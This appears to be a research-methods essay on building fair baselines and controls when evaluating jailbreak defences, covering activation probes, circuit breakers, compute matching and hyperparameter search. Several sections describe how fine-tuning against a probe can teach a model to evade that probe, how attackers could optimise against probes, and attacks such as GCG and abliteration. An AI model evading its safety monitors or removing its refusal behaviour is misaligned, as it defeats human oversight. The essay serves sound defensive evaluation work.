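Adding layers to a probe's input usually also adds capacity. Constitutional Classifiers++ (Cunningham et al.) concatenated the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 as input to its probe. The attack success rate against this probe was about 1.4% on the paper's collected jailbreaks, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse.

This tells a developer to use all the layers, since a linear probe costs almost nothing to run. It doesn't show that the layers contain different evidence of harm. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the all-layer probe has about 188,000 weights and a single-layer probe has 4,096. Two more arms would separate layers from width:

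1. Multiply the long vector by a fixed random matrix that reduces it to 4,096 numbers, and train a linear probe on those. This probe has the width of a single-layer probe but draws on every layer. It loses some information, so a poor score wouldn't settle much.
2. Keep a single layer and give the probe a hidden layer, so that it has about 188,000 weights.

If the enlarged single-layer probe also reached 1.4%, the extra layers would be unnecessary. This probe should also use its best layer, because a comparison with an arbitrary layer would mix the benefit of using several layers with the effect of picking a bad one.

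Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also varied capacity directly. They branched a classifier off the main model by retraining its last 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. Performance showed no clear trend with the number of layers retrained. Retraining just one layer did about as well as a separate classifier that used 25% as much compute as the main model. But one retrained layer is already far larger than a linear probe, so this result doesn't rule out that extra capacity helps smaller probes.

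In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe learned from graded scores from a large classifier, while the text classifiers earlier in the study learned from yes-or-no labels. This difference is less of a concern because Cunningham and colleagues tried both kinds of label for the probe and found similar performance.

### Equal width is not equal training

Padding can fail badly as a control for probe capacity, as Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) showed in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*. Padding is the usual way to give both probes the same number of inputs, with zeros filling the empty places in the probe that has fewer features. They studied vision transformers, which classify images, rather than language models, but the problem lies in how the probes are trained.

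The probes predicted whether the image classifier's answer was correct. One probe used the classifier's confidence, padded with zeros. The other used the confidence and routing features, which describe how the network directed its computation on that image. If the second probe does better, researchers commonly conclude that routing contains information about errors that the confidence lacks.

To test this inference, they created a situation in which it had to be false. They fitted a simple function that turns confidence into a probability of being correct. On separate data, they replaced the real labels with ones drawn at random from those probabilities. The new labels depended on confidence alone, so routing gave no further information about them.

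A small neural-network probe, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer, still showed a gain from routing in 308 of 600 evaluations, but a linear probe never showed one.

The cause was the rule for deciding which version of the MLP to keep. The software stopped training when validation accuracy stopped improving and restored the most accurate version. The comparison then scored the probes by log loss, which also depends on how good the probabilities are, and a probe can reach its best accuracy long before its probabilities are good. The accuracy rule in effect handicapped the baseline, which was the confidence-only probe. When every probe trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, the rule kept the confidence-only probe from epoch 18 on average and the probe with routing from epoch 37. Selecting by log loss instead kept them from epochs 56 and 42.

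Liang and colleagues found false gains in 50 of 120 evaluations when they selected versions by accuracy, and in none when they selected versions from the same training runs by log loss. They also wrote a second MLP in different software and replaced the routing features with random numbers. The random numbers appeared to help in 80 of 120 evaluations with selection by accuracy and in none with selection by log loss.

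Padding can also favour the baseline. In one test, adding any real-valued features to the MLP made it perform worse than the same MLP padded with zeros, even when the features were informative.

### Beating noise but not a shuffle

Random numbers are a weak control in another way. Liang and colleagues ran four groups of image classifiers with the full routing weights as features. In three groups, the real features beat random numbers with every seed, but they didn't beat shuffled features in any group.

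Shuffling gives each image the routing features of another image, so the numbers keep their usual ranges and correlations but no longer describe the right image. The two controls probably gave different results because independent random numbers are unusually easy to overfit, which makes them easy to beat. With only the noise control, the study would have supported a claim that the shuffle results contradict.

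A shuffle has its own flaw, because it also breaks the link between the new features and the old ones, such as the relationship between routing and confidence. A conditional permutation test is meant to preserve that link by favouring swaps that give images plausible features. The table shows how often each comparison found a false gain for the MLP in 1,920 evaluations with the artificial labels.

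| The real features compared with | Version chosen by accuracy | Version chosen by log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero padding | 528 | 0 |
| A full shuffle | 308 | 27 |
| Conditional permutations | 30 | 22 |

The corrected padding comparison produced no false gains, but it also missed real effects. When the researchers planted a small real signal in the features, the comparison found it in none of 20 attempts in each of two settings. The conditional test found it in 11 of 20 attempts in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other. The conditional test relies on an estimate of how routing depends on the outputs, so a bad estimate could still make its results wrong.

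A researcher comparing jailbreak probes can run the same check. She first fits a probe with the old features on half of the data. On the other half, she replaces the real labels with random ones drawn from that probe's predicted probabilities. She then runs the full comparison of the old features alone against the old and new features together, and repeats it 100 times with fresh labels. The new features can't add any information about these labels, so every reported gain is false. If 30 of the 100 runs report a gain, a gain on the real labels is weak evidence that the new features help.

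Adding features can improve even a perfectly trained probe without giving it new information. Suppose a feature O is equally often −1, 0 or 1, and the classifier is right 73% of the time at −1 and 1 but only half the time at 0. A linear probe that uses O to predict whether the classifier is right can do no better than give the same probability everywhere. Adding O² as a second feature lets it give the correct probability at each value, although O² is determined by O. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants a better monitor, but it does matter when a paper claims that its new layers contain information about harm that the old layers lack.

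### Sparse features and a better-pooled baseline

In language model research, pooling has produced a misleading gain for a new kind of feature. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number corresponds to a recognisable concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes on these numbers beat probes on ordinary activations. They collected 113 classification tasks and mainly used the model Gemma-2-9B.

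When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the sparse features won on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each sparse feature's maximum over all the tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probe still used only the last token. When the researchers also let the ordinary probe pool tokens with learned weights, the sparse features' share of wins dropped to 8.7%. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the counts may be small.

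Using the same pooling method for both arms can still favour one of them, so each kind of feature needs a method that suits it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max pooling, which an earlier study of sparse features had used for both arms, works badly for ordinary activations, probably because a single activation has no particular meaning and its maximum tells the probe little.

Their main test measured what the new features add for someone who already has good alternatives. For each task, they picked the best of several ordinary methods on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added sparse probes to the candidates and picked again. With plenty of balanced data, they picked a sparse probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average test score fell slightly.

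One of the tasks shows why the choice of token needs to be checked against the text. The probes used the last token to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. A single sparse feature ranked a random pair of one text from each source correctly 82% of the time, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A text-only classifier restricted to the final character would have revealed this shortcut in minutes.

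### Comparing a probe with a text-only classifier

Everything in a model's activations comes from the text it has processed, so a strong enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. The practical question is how large that classifier has to be. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained their probes and text classifiers on the same roughly 70,000 prompts, so the labels favoured neither method. A linear probe kept up with a classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute, which suggests that the activations are worth using. But the classifiers were themselves language models, so the comparison changes capacity as well as features. Longer training might also have improved the small classifiers.

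In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers and almost matched the larger, which Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. All three had a 0.1% refusal rate on ordinary conversations, but the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave the lowest ASR. Combining any two detectors might help, so the average of the two text classifiers is a good control. That combination improved only modestly. The probe's scores also had a lower rank correlation with the larger classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores had with each other. These results suggest that the probe adds something different from a second text classifier. The researchers chose each pair's weights on the test set, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the best combination.

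Attackers could not adapt to the probe in either Anthropic comparison. A probe is part of the model that the attacker is manipulating, so a direct attack may weaken it more than it would weaken a separate classifier.

### Detecting harmful states or rerouting them

Zou and colleagues also tried probes as an alternative to rerouting. They trained the probes on the circuit-breaker data and replaced the answer with a refusal if any token was flagged. They set the threshold so that the over-refusal rate on real conversations matched that of the rerouted model. The attack success rate (ASR) is an average over plain requests and four attacks.

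| | Mistral ASR | Mistral over-refusal | Llama-3 ASR | Llama-3 over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added defence | 80.6% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| MLP probe | 14.3% | 3.6% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Rerouting | 11.2% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 6.2% |

A linear probe that leaves the model unchanged achieved 89% of rerouting's reduction in ASR on Mistral and 80% on Llama-3. Anyone proposing a new way to train against harmful states should include this arm to measure how much of the benefit detection alone can provide.

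Probe capacity explains a good part of the remaining gap. On Mistral, replacing the linear probe with an MLP closed 4.7 of the 7.8 points separating it from rerouting. On Llama-3, it closed 2.2 of 5.9 points. A larger probe might close more.

The comparison doesn't isolate the role, because the features also differ. The probes used only the answer's tokens, at layer 16 of Mistral and the last layer of Llama-3. Rerouting on Llama-3 used layers 10 and 20, and included the user's text along with the answer. A probe on layers 10 and 20 would be an easy arm to add.

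The attacker also didn't know about the probe or try to evade it, as Zou and colleagues point out, so the results probably overstate how well the probes work. On Mistral, the MLP probe beat rerouting against the embedding attack, 13.0% to 15.7% (lower is better), but an attacker who knew about the probe could also optimize for a low probe score. This problem doesn't arise with plain requests, where rerouting did much better than the probe, 4.9% to 12.5%.

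### Why a training probe can't grade the result

Some defences include a probe's score in the training loss, so the same probe can't show whether the defence worked. Suppose harmful text has a score of 3 before the sigmoid σ, and the probe's weight vector w has length 1. Moving the activations 6 units against w changes the score to −3, and the probe's probability of harm drops from 95% to 5%. The activations don't change in any direction at right angles to w, and the model may still use those directions to write the same harmful text. The low score shows only that training reduced the score. The consistency measure in the triplet-loss study had the same weakness.

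Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used several kinds of probe to deal with this problem. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic internet comments. A scorer picked the least and most toxic replies to each comment, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. The scorer was a text classifier in the baseline arm, a single probe in the second arm, and the average of ten probes in the third.

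They then measured AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random toxic reply a higher score than a random non-toxic one, for three groups of probes:

- the training probes, which had picked the replies;
- held-out probes, trained beforehand on other data and never used in DPO;
- retrained probes, fitted from scratch to the finished model's activations.

If only the training probes fail, the model has probably learned to evade those specific probes. If the held-out probes also fail but retrained probes work, the model still represents toxicity, but in a different way. If the retrained probes fail too, a linear probe can no longer detect toxicity well from the probed layer.

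| Scorer | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model gave toxic replies 23% of the time, so all three arms reduced toxicity. Unexpectedly, toxicity remained easier to detect after training with probes than after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO rewards the model for keeping the features that separate good replies from bad ones.

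I would be an overstatement to call this settled, given one seed and 100 test comments.

 The difference between 11% and 15% is four replies.

The scoring also favoured the baseline. The same text classifier labelled the probes' training data, picked the replies in the baseline arm and counted the toxic replies at the end. The baseline arm was therefore trained against the classifier that scored it, and its 11% may be too low. The toxic replies that remained in that arm may also have been borderline, and so harder for any probe to detect. Using a different judge, or having a person read the 100 replies from each arm, would test both possibilities.

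Held-out probes aren't fully independent. The weight vectors of the ten probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.25, whereas the similarity between two random directions in a thousand-dimensional space is typically within about 0.03 of zero. The probes therefore partly share a direction, and a model that evades one may partly evade the others.

Wehner and Fritz also used the probe more directly than in DPO, where it only picks the replies. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's predicted probability of toxicity to the loss, so that training could adjust the activations to lower that probability. Ordinary fine-tuning produced 38% toxic replies, and the added penalty reduced this to 35%. With one probe in the loss, the training probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary fine-tuning, while retrained probes reached 0.973. Slight evasion of the training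 probe would produce this pattern, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

A probe with a high AUC can also fail in use, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless replies. A monitor that kept its old threshold would then miss toxic replies it used to catch, even with the same AUC. Researchers who train against a probe should therefore report how many harmful replies the held-out probes miss at the thresholds set before training.

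## Isolating extra training compute

In the running example, training the old defence with four times the compute lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 20% to 13%. That is half of the 14-point improvement in the paper, achieved without changing the method. This arm is easy to leave out because two defences can use very different amounts of compute even when they train for the same number of steps on the same examples.

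### What to count

Papers describe the amount of training in several units, and each of them omits something.

| Unit | What it omits |
| --- | --- |
| Steps | The batch size, the length of the texts and the work done within each step |
| Tokens processed | The size of the model and the number of passes over each token |
| Distinct examples | How often training repeats them |
| FLOP | Memory, and the time a GPU spends waiting |
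| GPU-hours | The speed of the GPU and the efficiency of the code |

Running times can also be misleading, because runs of similar length can use very different amounts of compute. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports fine-tuning a reasoning model in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or 6.9 GPU-hours. The circuit-breaker run took 20 minutes on one GPU, or a third of a GPU-hour.

FLOP is the best unit for comparing compute across arms because it doesn't depend on the hardware. GPU-hours are also worth reporting because they determine the cost.

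### A circuit-breaker step in FLOP

Running text through a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Ordinary training adds a backward pass of about 4N, half to carry the error signal back through the layers and half to compute a gradient for every weight. LoRA computes weight gradients only for its small adapters, so its backward pass takes about 2N.

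| Part of a circuit-breaker step | FLOP per token |
| --- | --- |
| Forward pass through the frozen original model | 2N |
| Forward pass through the defended copy | 2N |
| Backward pass through the defended copy | 2N |
| Total | 6N |

Training with adapters takes a total of 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of model parameters, or 48 billion FLOP for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training all the weights would raise the total to 8N, or 64 billion.

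Now suppose that a new defence simulates an attack before each update. It takes eight attack steps on the harmful texts, each with a forward and a backward pass through the defended copy, at 4N per step. This adds 32N per harmful token, bringing the total to 38N. Harmless tokens still require 6N. If the batch contains equal numbers of both, the average is 22N, about 3.7 times the baseline's compute. Both papers could accurately report 150 steps with a batch size of 16, so readers could not detect the difference from those figures.

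The count excludes the adapters' arithmetic, which is tiny, and the part of the attention computation that grows with text length. Some programs save memory by repeating the forward pass during the backward pass, which adds at most 2N each time.

A larger error can arise when a loss needs only part of the network. The circuit-breaker loss uses no layer above 20, and Llama-3-8B has 32 layers. A program that stops at layer 20 does about two thirds of the computation, or 4N per token. An attack that tries to make harmful answers more likely still needs the whole network because it uses the model's output. The new defence then averages 20N, and the ratio rises from 3.7 to 5. When the conclusion depends on such a difference, a profiler can count the operations the program actually performs.

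Some compute is used before training starts. Fitting a probe to a model's activations takes one forward pass over the text, at 2N FLOP per token, where N is the model's parameter count, and the probe adds almost nothing. Generating data can take far more. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes the examples for an 8-billion-parameter one, generating each token takes at least 140 billion FLOP, and training on it once takes 48 billion. This compute cancels out when every arm uses the same data, but it belongs in the total for any arm that has its own data. Tuning has a separate compute budget.

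### Three ways to control for compute

A researcher can train the baseline for longer, train the new defence for less time, or plot both methods' results against compute. The table shows the first two options, using the compute figures just calculated.

| Comparison | Baseline | New defence | What still differs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal steps | 150 steps | 150 steps | The new defence uses 3.7 times the FLOP |
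| Longer baseline | 550 steps | 150 steps | The baseline processes 3.7 times as many examples |
| Shorter new defence | 150 steps | 41 steps | The new defence processes 27% as many examples |

Training the baseline for longer shows whether the old method would have done as well with the new budget. In the running example it wouldn't, because the new defence is still 7 points ahead when both have four times the compute. Training the new defence for less time shows whether it helps someone who has only the old budget. At that budget, it is 10 points ahead. A paper that reports either figure should also state the budget.

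Both controls compare the defences at a single budget. A curve across several budgets takes more runs but is much more informative. The researcher trains each defence at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the original budget and plots ASR against FLOP, with FLOP on a logarithmic scale. If the original run takes 20 minutes, the four baseline runs take five hours in total, and the new defence needs about the same. The researcher should also report the over-refusal rate for every run.

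### Finding data for the extra steps

A researcher can train the baseline for longer by repeating the existing examples, which increases compute but keeps the data fixed. Adding new examples would increase the amount of data as well.

Yang used repetition to test a method that generates its own training text. The method finds pairs of related documents in a collection and trains a model to write one from the other. It then uses that model to generate new documents and trains a language model on both the old and new text. The smaller experiment had 10 billion tokens of real text and a training budget of 200 billion tokens. Comparing the method with a model trained on the 10 billion tokens only once would not have separated the benefit of the new documents from the benefit of 20 times as much training.

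The baseline trained on the same 10 billion tokens 20 times. A third arm, the oracle, trained on the same total number of tokens, drawn from as many different real documents as possible. Larger experiments used 50 billion tokens of real text and trained for a trillion tokens in total. Yang reports that the method outperformed the repetition baseline at the scales tested and closed up to 60% of the gap to an oracle with 20 times as much distinct text.

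The arms are matched on training tokens, but this doesn't account for the compute used to generate the new documents. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes at least 2N FLOP, and training all the weights on it takes 6N. A generated token used once in training therefore takes at least a third more compute than a real one, not counting the compute used to train the generator.

The same three arms would suit a defence that comes with newly generated harmful examples. One arm repeats the old examples, another adds the generated ones, and a third adds the same number of real examples from an existing collection. If repeating the old examples works as well as adding the generated ones, the improvement came from longer training.

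### When longer training weakens the baseline

More training doesn't always improve the baseline. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) studied image classifiers trained against simulated attacks. Past a certain point, further training made the classifiers more robust on the training images but less robust on new ones. Stopping the standard method at the right moment matched the gains of almost all the recent improvements to it, so many new algorithms had apparently been compared with a baseline that was trained for too long.

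Some of the losses in jailbreak defences carry a similar risk. Simko and colleagues point out that the distance terms in RepBend's loss can fall without limit, so RepBend needs a careful stopping rule. The released Llama version solved 49% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, against 75% for the undefended model. Training it four times as long would probably ruin the model, and outperforming it then would not show that the new method is better. The margins in the triplet loss stop it from pushing representations apart beyond a fixed distance, so the number of training steps matters much less.

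A baseline trained for longer also needs its own schedule. In circuit breakers, the weights on the two loss terms depend on t/T, the fraction of the run completed. At step 75 of a 150-step run, the rerouting loss still has three times the weight of the retain loss, but at the end of a 75-step run the two weights are equal. A checkpoint saved halfway through a long run therefore differs from the final model of a shorter run, and shouldn't be plotted as one on a curve.

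Extending the run without changing T is worse. If T stays at 150, the weight on the rerouting loss reaches zero at step 300 and then turns negative, so training would reward the model for restoring its harmful states. With α = 10, the weight would be −10 by step 600. A researcher who made this mistake would conclude that circuit breakers can't benefit from extra compute, even though a one-line coding error caused the result.

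The remaining choice is which checkpoint to test. A simple rule is to save ten checkpoints from each arm, evenly spaced through its run, discard any that exceed a fixed over-refusal rate, and keep the one with the lowest ASR on a validation set of attacks. Both arms should follow the same rule, and neither should use the test attacks to choose a checkpoint. If the longer baseline's best checkpoint comes early in its run, the extra compute doesn't help it, and the paper should report this.

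### The arm missing from the triplet-loss study

In the triplet-loss study, arm A3 uses the complete loss and A4 adds simulated attacks. Every 30 steps, A4's training program picks a random layer between 0 and 20 and trains a new attack module there until it converges, for a total of about 37 modules over 1,100 steps. In between, it updates the current module every other step. About 30% of the harmful activations in training come from the attacked model.

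Simko and colleagues report that A4 takes up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU for Llama-3-8B, whereas Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers in 20 minutes on an A100. A4 therefore uses up to 36 times as many GPU-hours. The H200 also has about three times the A100's peak speed, so the gap in FLOP could exceed a factor of 100. Some of this gap comes from A4's longer training (1,100 steps instead of 150) rather than from its attacks.

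The missing arm is A3 trained with as much compute as A4, with its own schedule and checkpoint choice. If it matched A4, the attacks would have no advantage over longer training. It would also be useful to train A4 with only as much compute as A3. Both arms are hard to set up because the paper doesn't give A3's training time.

A4 may not have much of a gain over A3 to explain. Against embedding attacks, A4 did better than A3 according to one judge and worse according to the other. On REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger relative of GCG, A3 stopped all 80 attacks and A4 let 3 through by the HarmBench judge's count. The longer A3 run would need to be tested against the full set of attacks, since a single average could hide these disagreements.

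Training compute is a poor reason to skip the compute-matched control. Each REINFORCE-GCG attack took 2 GPU-hours, so attacking one arm with all 80 requests took about 160 GPU-hours, 13 times as many as the longest training run.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points don't show how much extra training an improvement is worth. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure that does, the compute-equivalent gain. They used it for techniques such as giving a language model a calculator or a web browser. The calculation has four steps:

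1. Train a model without the improvement, using compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a model with the improvement, also using C, and measure its performance p*.
3. Find C′, the compute that a model without the improvement needs to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that using five times as much training compute would produce the same improvement. Each model's training has to make the best use of its compute, because a badly trained baseline inflates the gain.

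For the imaginary defence, the old loss and features give an ASR of 20% at the baseline's compute and 13% at four times that. If the points in between lie on a straight line on log-log axes, the old defence would need about 2.1 times its compute to match the new features alone, which give 16%, and about 1.4 times to match the new loss alone, which gives 18%. The new features and loss together give 10%, which the old defence doesn't reach even with four times the compute. Extending the line suggests it would need about 9 times, but nobody has trained it with more than four times the compute, so the paper should only claim a gain of "more than 4 times".

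Davidson and colleagues could often give only such lower bounds, because they worked from published results. For example, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with access to tools beat GPT-3 on some benchmarks. They estimated that GPT-3 used over 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20-fold.

Listing the compute used for each improvement separately makes sense when fine-tuning takes under 1% of the original training compute. For a defence, however, fine-tuning accounts for all the added compute. If 150 steps with simulated attacks give the same attack success rate (ASR) as 450 steps of the baseline, the gain is 3 when measured in steps. But each step with attacks takes 22N FLOP per token instead of 6N, so the gain measured in FLOP is only about 0.8, which means the baseline uses less compute.

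The gain also depends on the test. InstructGPT, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, had an estimated gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but no gain on many of the rest. A defence could easily show a gain of 10 against GCG and none against prefill attacks.

### Loss-matched compute and token filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied the same idea in reverse to measure how much a safety method reduces a model's capabilities. They wanted to limit what a language model learns about a dangerous subject, and used medicine as a harmless substitute. One version of their filter removes whole documents about medicine from the training text, while another replaces only the medical tokens with a placeholder.

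To compare the filtering methods, they measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles, which is how badly the model predicts the text. They then calculated how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, by interpolating between unfiltered models of different sizes on logarithmic axes. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, meaning that an unfiltered model reached the same loss with about a thirtieth of the compute. Replacing tokens gave a slowdown of more than 7,000.

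The second number, a factor of 7,000, is uncertain. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size when researchers scale the data along with the model, so the largest model used perhaps 900 times as much compute as the smallest. If the unfiltered models cover the same sizes, a factor of 7,000 is outside their range and relies on extrapolating the line. The evidence still shows token filtering far outperforming document filtering, but "several hundred or more" would be a safer claim.

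Comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss works here because every model has the same prediction task. It doesn't work for two defences with different training losses, because a cosine loss of 0.2 and a triplet loss of 0.2 measure different things. For defences, the quantity to match is the attack success rate at a fixed over-refusal rate.

The measure also fails once scores hit a floor. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, as an untrained model would. Rathi and Radford included exams and written answers for a different reason, namely that leaving medical tokens out of the training loss very directly affects the loss on medical text.

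### DataShield and a random fifth of the data

A method can also look better because it involves less training. When harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, as in the replay experiment, a defence that discards some of the task data may help partly by reducing the amount of fine-tuning.

*DataShield* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) included a control for this. The method gives every training example a risk score, based on whether its activations in three other models look more like those of unsafe or safe answers. One version removes the riskiest 20% of examples. Another keeps all the text but masks the riskiest 20% of response segments, so that they don't count in the loss. The control for each version removes or masks a random 20% instead. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over two training sets, four models and two sets of harmful requests.

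| | Removing examples | Masking segments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on all the data | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Random 20% | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| DataShield's 20% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

Random removal accounts for 5.6 of the 32.9 points that DataShield gains by removing examples. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset, it accounts for about 13 of 45 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from choosing the right examples, but a paper without the random-removal control would have overstated how much that choice contributes.

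Random masking hardly changes the average. Masked segments still pass through the model, so masking saves almost no compute, whereas removing examples shortens training if the number of epochs stays the same. Shorter training may therefore explain some of the effect of random removal, though this result doesn't prove it.

The 20% budget is a share of examples or segments, not of tokens or FLOP. If the riskiest examples are unusually long, removing them cuts training compute by more than 20%, and the random control cuts it by less. Drawing random examples with the same lengths would fix this.

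The filters also differ in how much compute they use. For about 14,000 examples, Wu and colleagues measured 64 minutes for DataShield's example filter and 835 minutes for an earlier method called SEAL, about 13 times as long. Peak memory was 48 GB for DataShield and 291 GB for SEAL, on GPUs with 96 GB each, so SEAL needs at least four of them. If these are clock times and all four GPUs were in use throughout, SEAL used about 52 times as many GPU-hours. DataShield's scores also carry over to other target models, so they can be reused when somebody fine-tunes several models on the same data.

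### Credit for using compute well

Researchers who propose a defence that needs more training compute may object to matching compute with the baseline. If the old method stops improving after 150 steps and the new one keeps improving, then the ability to use more compute is part of what the new method offers. Limiting it to the old method's compute would hide its main advantage.

Plotting each method's results against training compute shows whether the objection is valid. If the baseline levels off at 12% while the new defence falls to 6% and then 3%, the new method deserves credit for making use of the extra compute. If both curves keep falling and stay the same distance apart on the compute axis, using the new method is equivalent to multiplying the baseline's compute by a fixed factor, and the new method is no better at using more. If the curves meet, the new method saves money for people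 with small budgets but doesn't help a developer who can afford to train for longer.

The curves move apart for token filtering, because the slowdown grew with model size. The running example is much less clear. Four times the compute stops 35% of the successful attacks on the old defence and 40% of those on the new one, but the attack success rate falls by more percentage points for the old defence (7, against 4 for the new one). With only two budgets per defence, we can't tell whether either curve is levelling off. A third pair of runs, at 16 times the original compute, would be the most useful addition.

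Researchers should tune the baseline before concluding that it has levelled off. The flattening may come from a learning rate that decays too early, too few examples, or a rerouting loss that has already reached zero. Badly chosen target layers can also flatten the curve, and may be why circuit breakers stayed weak on Qwen after longer training. A flat curve from a badly placed loss is weak evidence of how much the method would gain from extra compute at better layers.

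## Giving every method the same hyperparameter search

Researchers usually choose hyperparameters by running several trials, each of which trains and evaluates one configuration, and keeping the best configuration. A method that is given more trials usually gets a better reported result, even when it is no better than the method it is compared with.

### How search creates an improvement

Suppose that two groups test the same defence under different names (this example is invented). Its attack success rate (ASR) depends on the configuration and falls anywhere between 5% and 25%, with all values equally likely. A group that picks one configuration at random gets 15% on average. A group that tries n random configurations and keeps the best can expect

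lowest ASR = 5 + 20/(n + 1).

The chance that all n trials land above x is ((25 − x)/20)ⁿ, and integrating it over x from 5 to 25 gives the 20/(n + 1) in the formula.

Four trials give 9% and nineteen give 6%. If a paper runs a defence once as the "old" method and tunes the same defence with nineteen trials as the "new" one, it can expect to report 15% against 6%, a 9-point gain that comes entirely from the search. The first three extra trials account for 6 of those points and the next fifteen for only 3, so even a small search for the baseline removes much of the unfairness.

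Real results are rarely spread so evenly. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a way to calculate the expected best result from trials that a researcher has already run. For N random trials with ASRs sorted from lowest to highest, a₁ to a_N, the expected best of n is

Σᵢ aᵢ · [ ((N − i + 1)/N)ⁿ − ((N − i)/N)ⁿ ].

The term in brackets is the chance that aᵢ is the lowest of n values drawn from the list, with repeats allowed. If five trials gave 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 25%, the expected best result is 16% for one trial, 12.6% for two and 9.6% for five. Plotting this curve for both methods shows whether the new one does better at every budget or only after a long search. Dodge and colleagues found several published comparisons whose outcome would have changed with a larger or smaller budget.

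The formula assumes the trials are independent. Many search programs, such as Optuna, use the results of earlier trials to pick later ones. With those programs, the researcher has to repeat the whole search a few times to see how much the best result varies.

### Old methods that caught up after tuning

Metric learning, the field that the triplet loss comes from, has already had this problem. Its papers often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gave each loss the same network and 50 trials of automated hyperparameter search, and the old losses then performed about as well as the new ones.

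In the same year, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* re-tested methods for training image classifiers to work on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches after training on photographs. Every method got the same random search, and none of the specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that such a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings.

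In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), Dahl, Schneider and colleagues write about optimisers, the rules for updating a network's weights. They note that weak baselines make claims of progress hard to trust, and they treat the hyperparameter search ranges as part of the method. Their benchmark either allows a fixed number of tuning trials or counts all tuning towards the training time.

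Unequal tuning has remained a problem in language-model training. Papers on new optimisers had claimed training speeds 1.4 to 2 times that of AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimiser carefully and found that the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

### Equal in what respect?

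"The same search" can mean several things, and they conflict when two methods differ in cost or in their number of settings.

| What the researcher makes equal | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- |
| Number of trials | A method with more settings needs more trials to find a good combination |
| Compute | A cheap method gets far more trials than an expensive one |
| Search ranges | A range that suits one method may leave out every good value for another |
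| Human effort | It is hard to measure, and researchers know their own method best |

Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range works, and a configuration succeeds only if all its hyperparameters are in their working ranges. With two hyperparameters, one configuration in 9 succeeds, and 30 random trials have a 97% chance of including at least one success. With six, only one in 729 succeeds, and the chance drops to 4%. In this example, giving both methods the same number of trials would strongly favour the one with fewer hyperparameters. This may be fair if the question is which method is easier to use, but it is weak evidence of which is better when well tuned.

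Extra hyperparameters can also help a method by letting it fit the validation data more closely. Its developers may already have narrowed the search ranges around values that worked in earlier experiments. Thirty trials in a narrow range can then find better values than a hundred in a wide one, and reported search budgets seldom include that earlier work.

A reasonable default is to give each method the same number of trials, in a range around its own published settings, and to report the compute used. The range might extend from a tenth to ten times the published learning rate, and further if a method's best value lies at the edge.

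### Thirty trials against three

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) shows how much these measures can differ. It studies a defense against abliteration, an attack that finds the direction in a model's activations separating harmful from harmless prompts and removes it to stop the model from refusing. The defense edits a few neurons so that harmful prompts also produce a strong decoy signal. The attacker then removes mostly the decoy, and the model still refuses harmful prompts.

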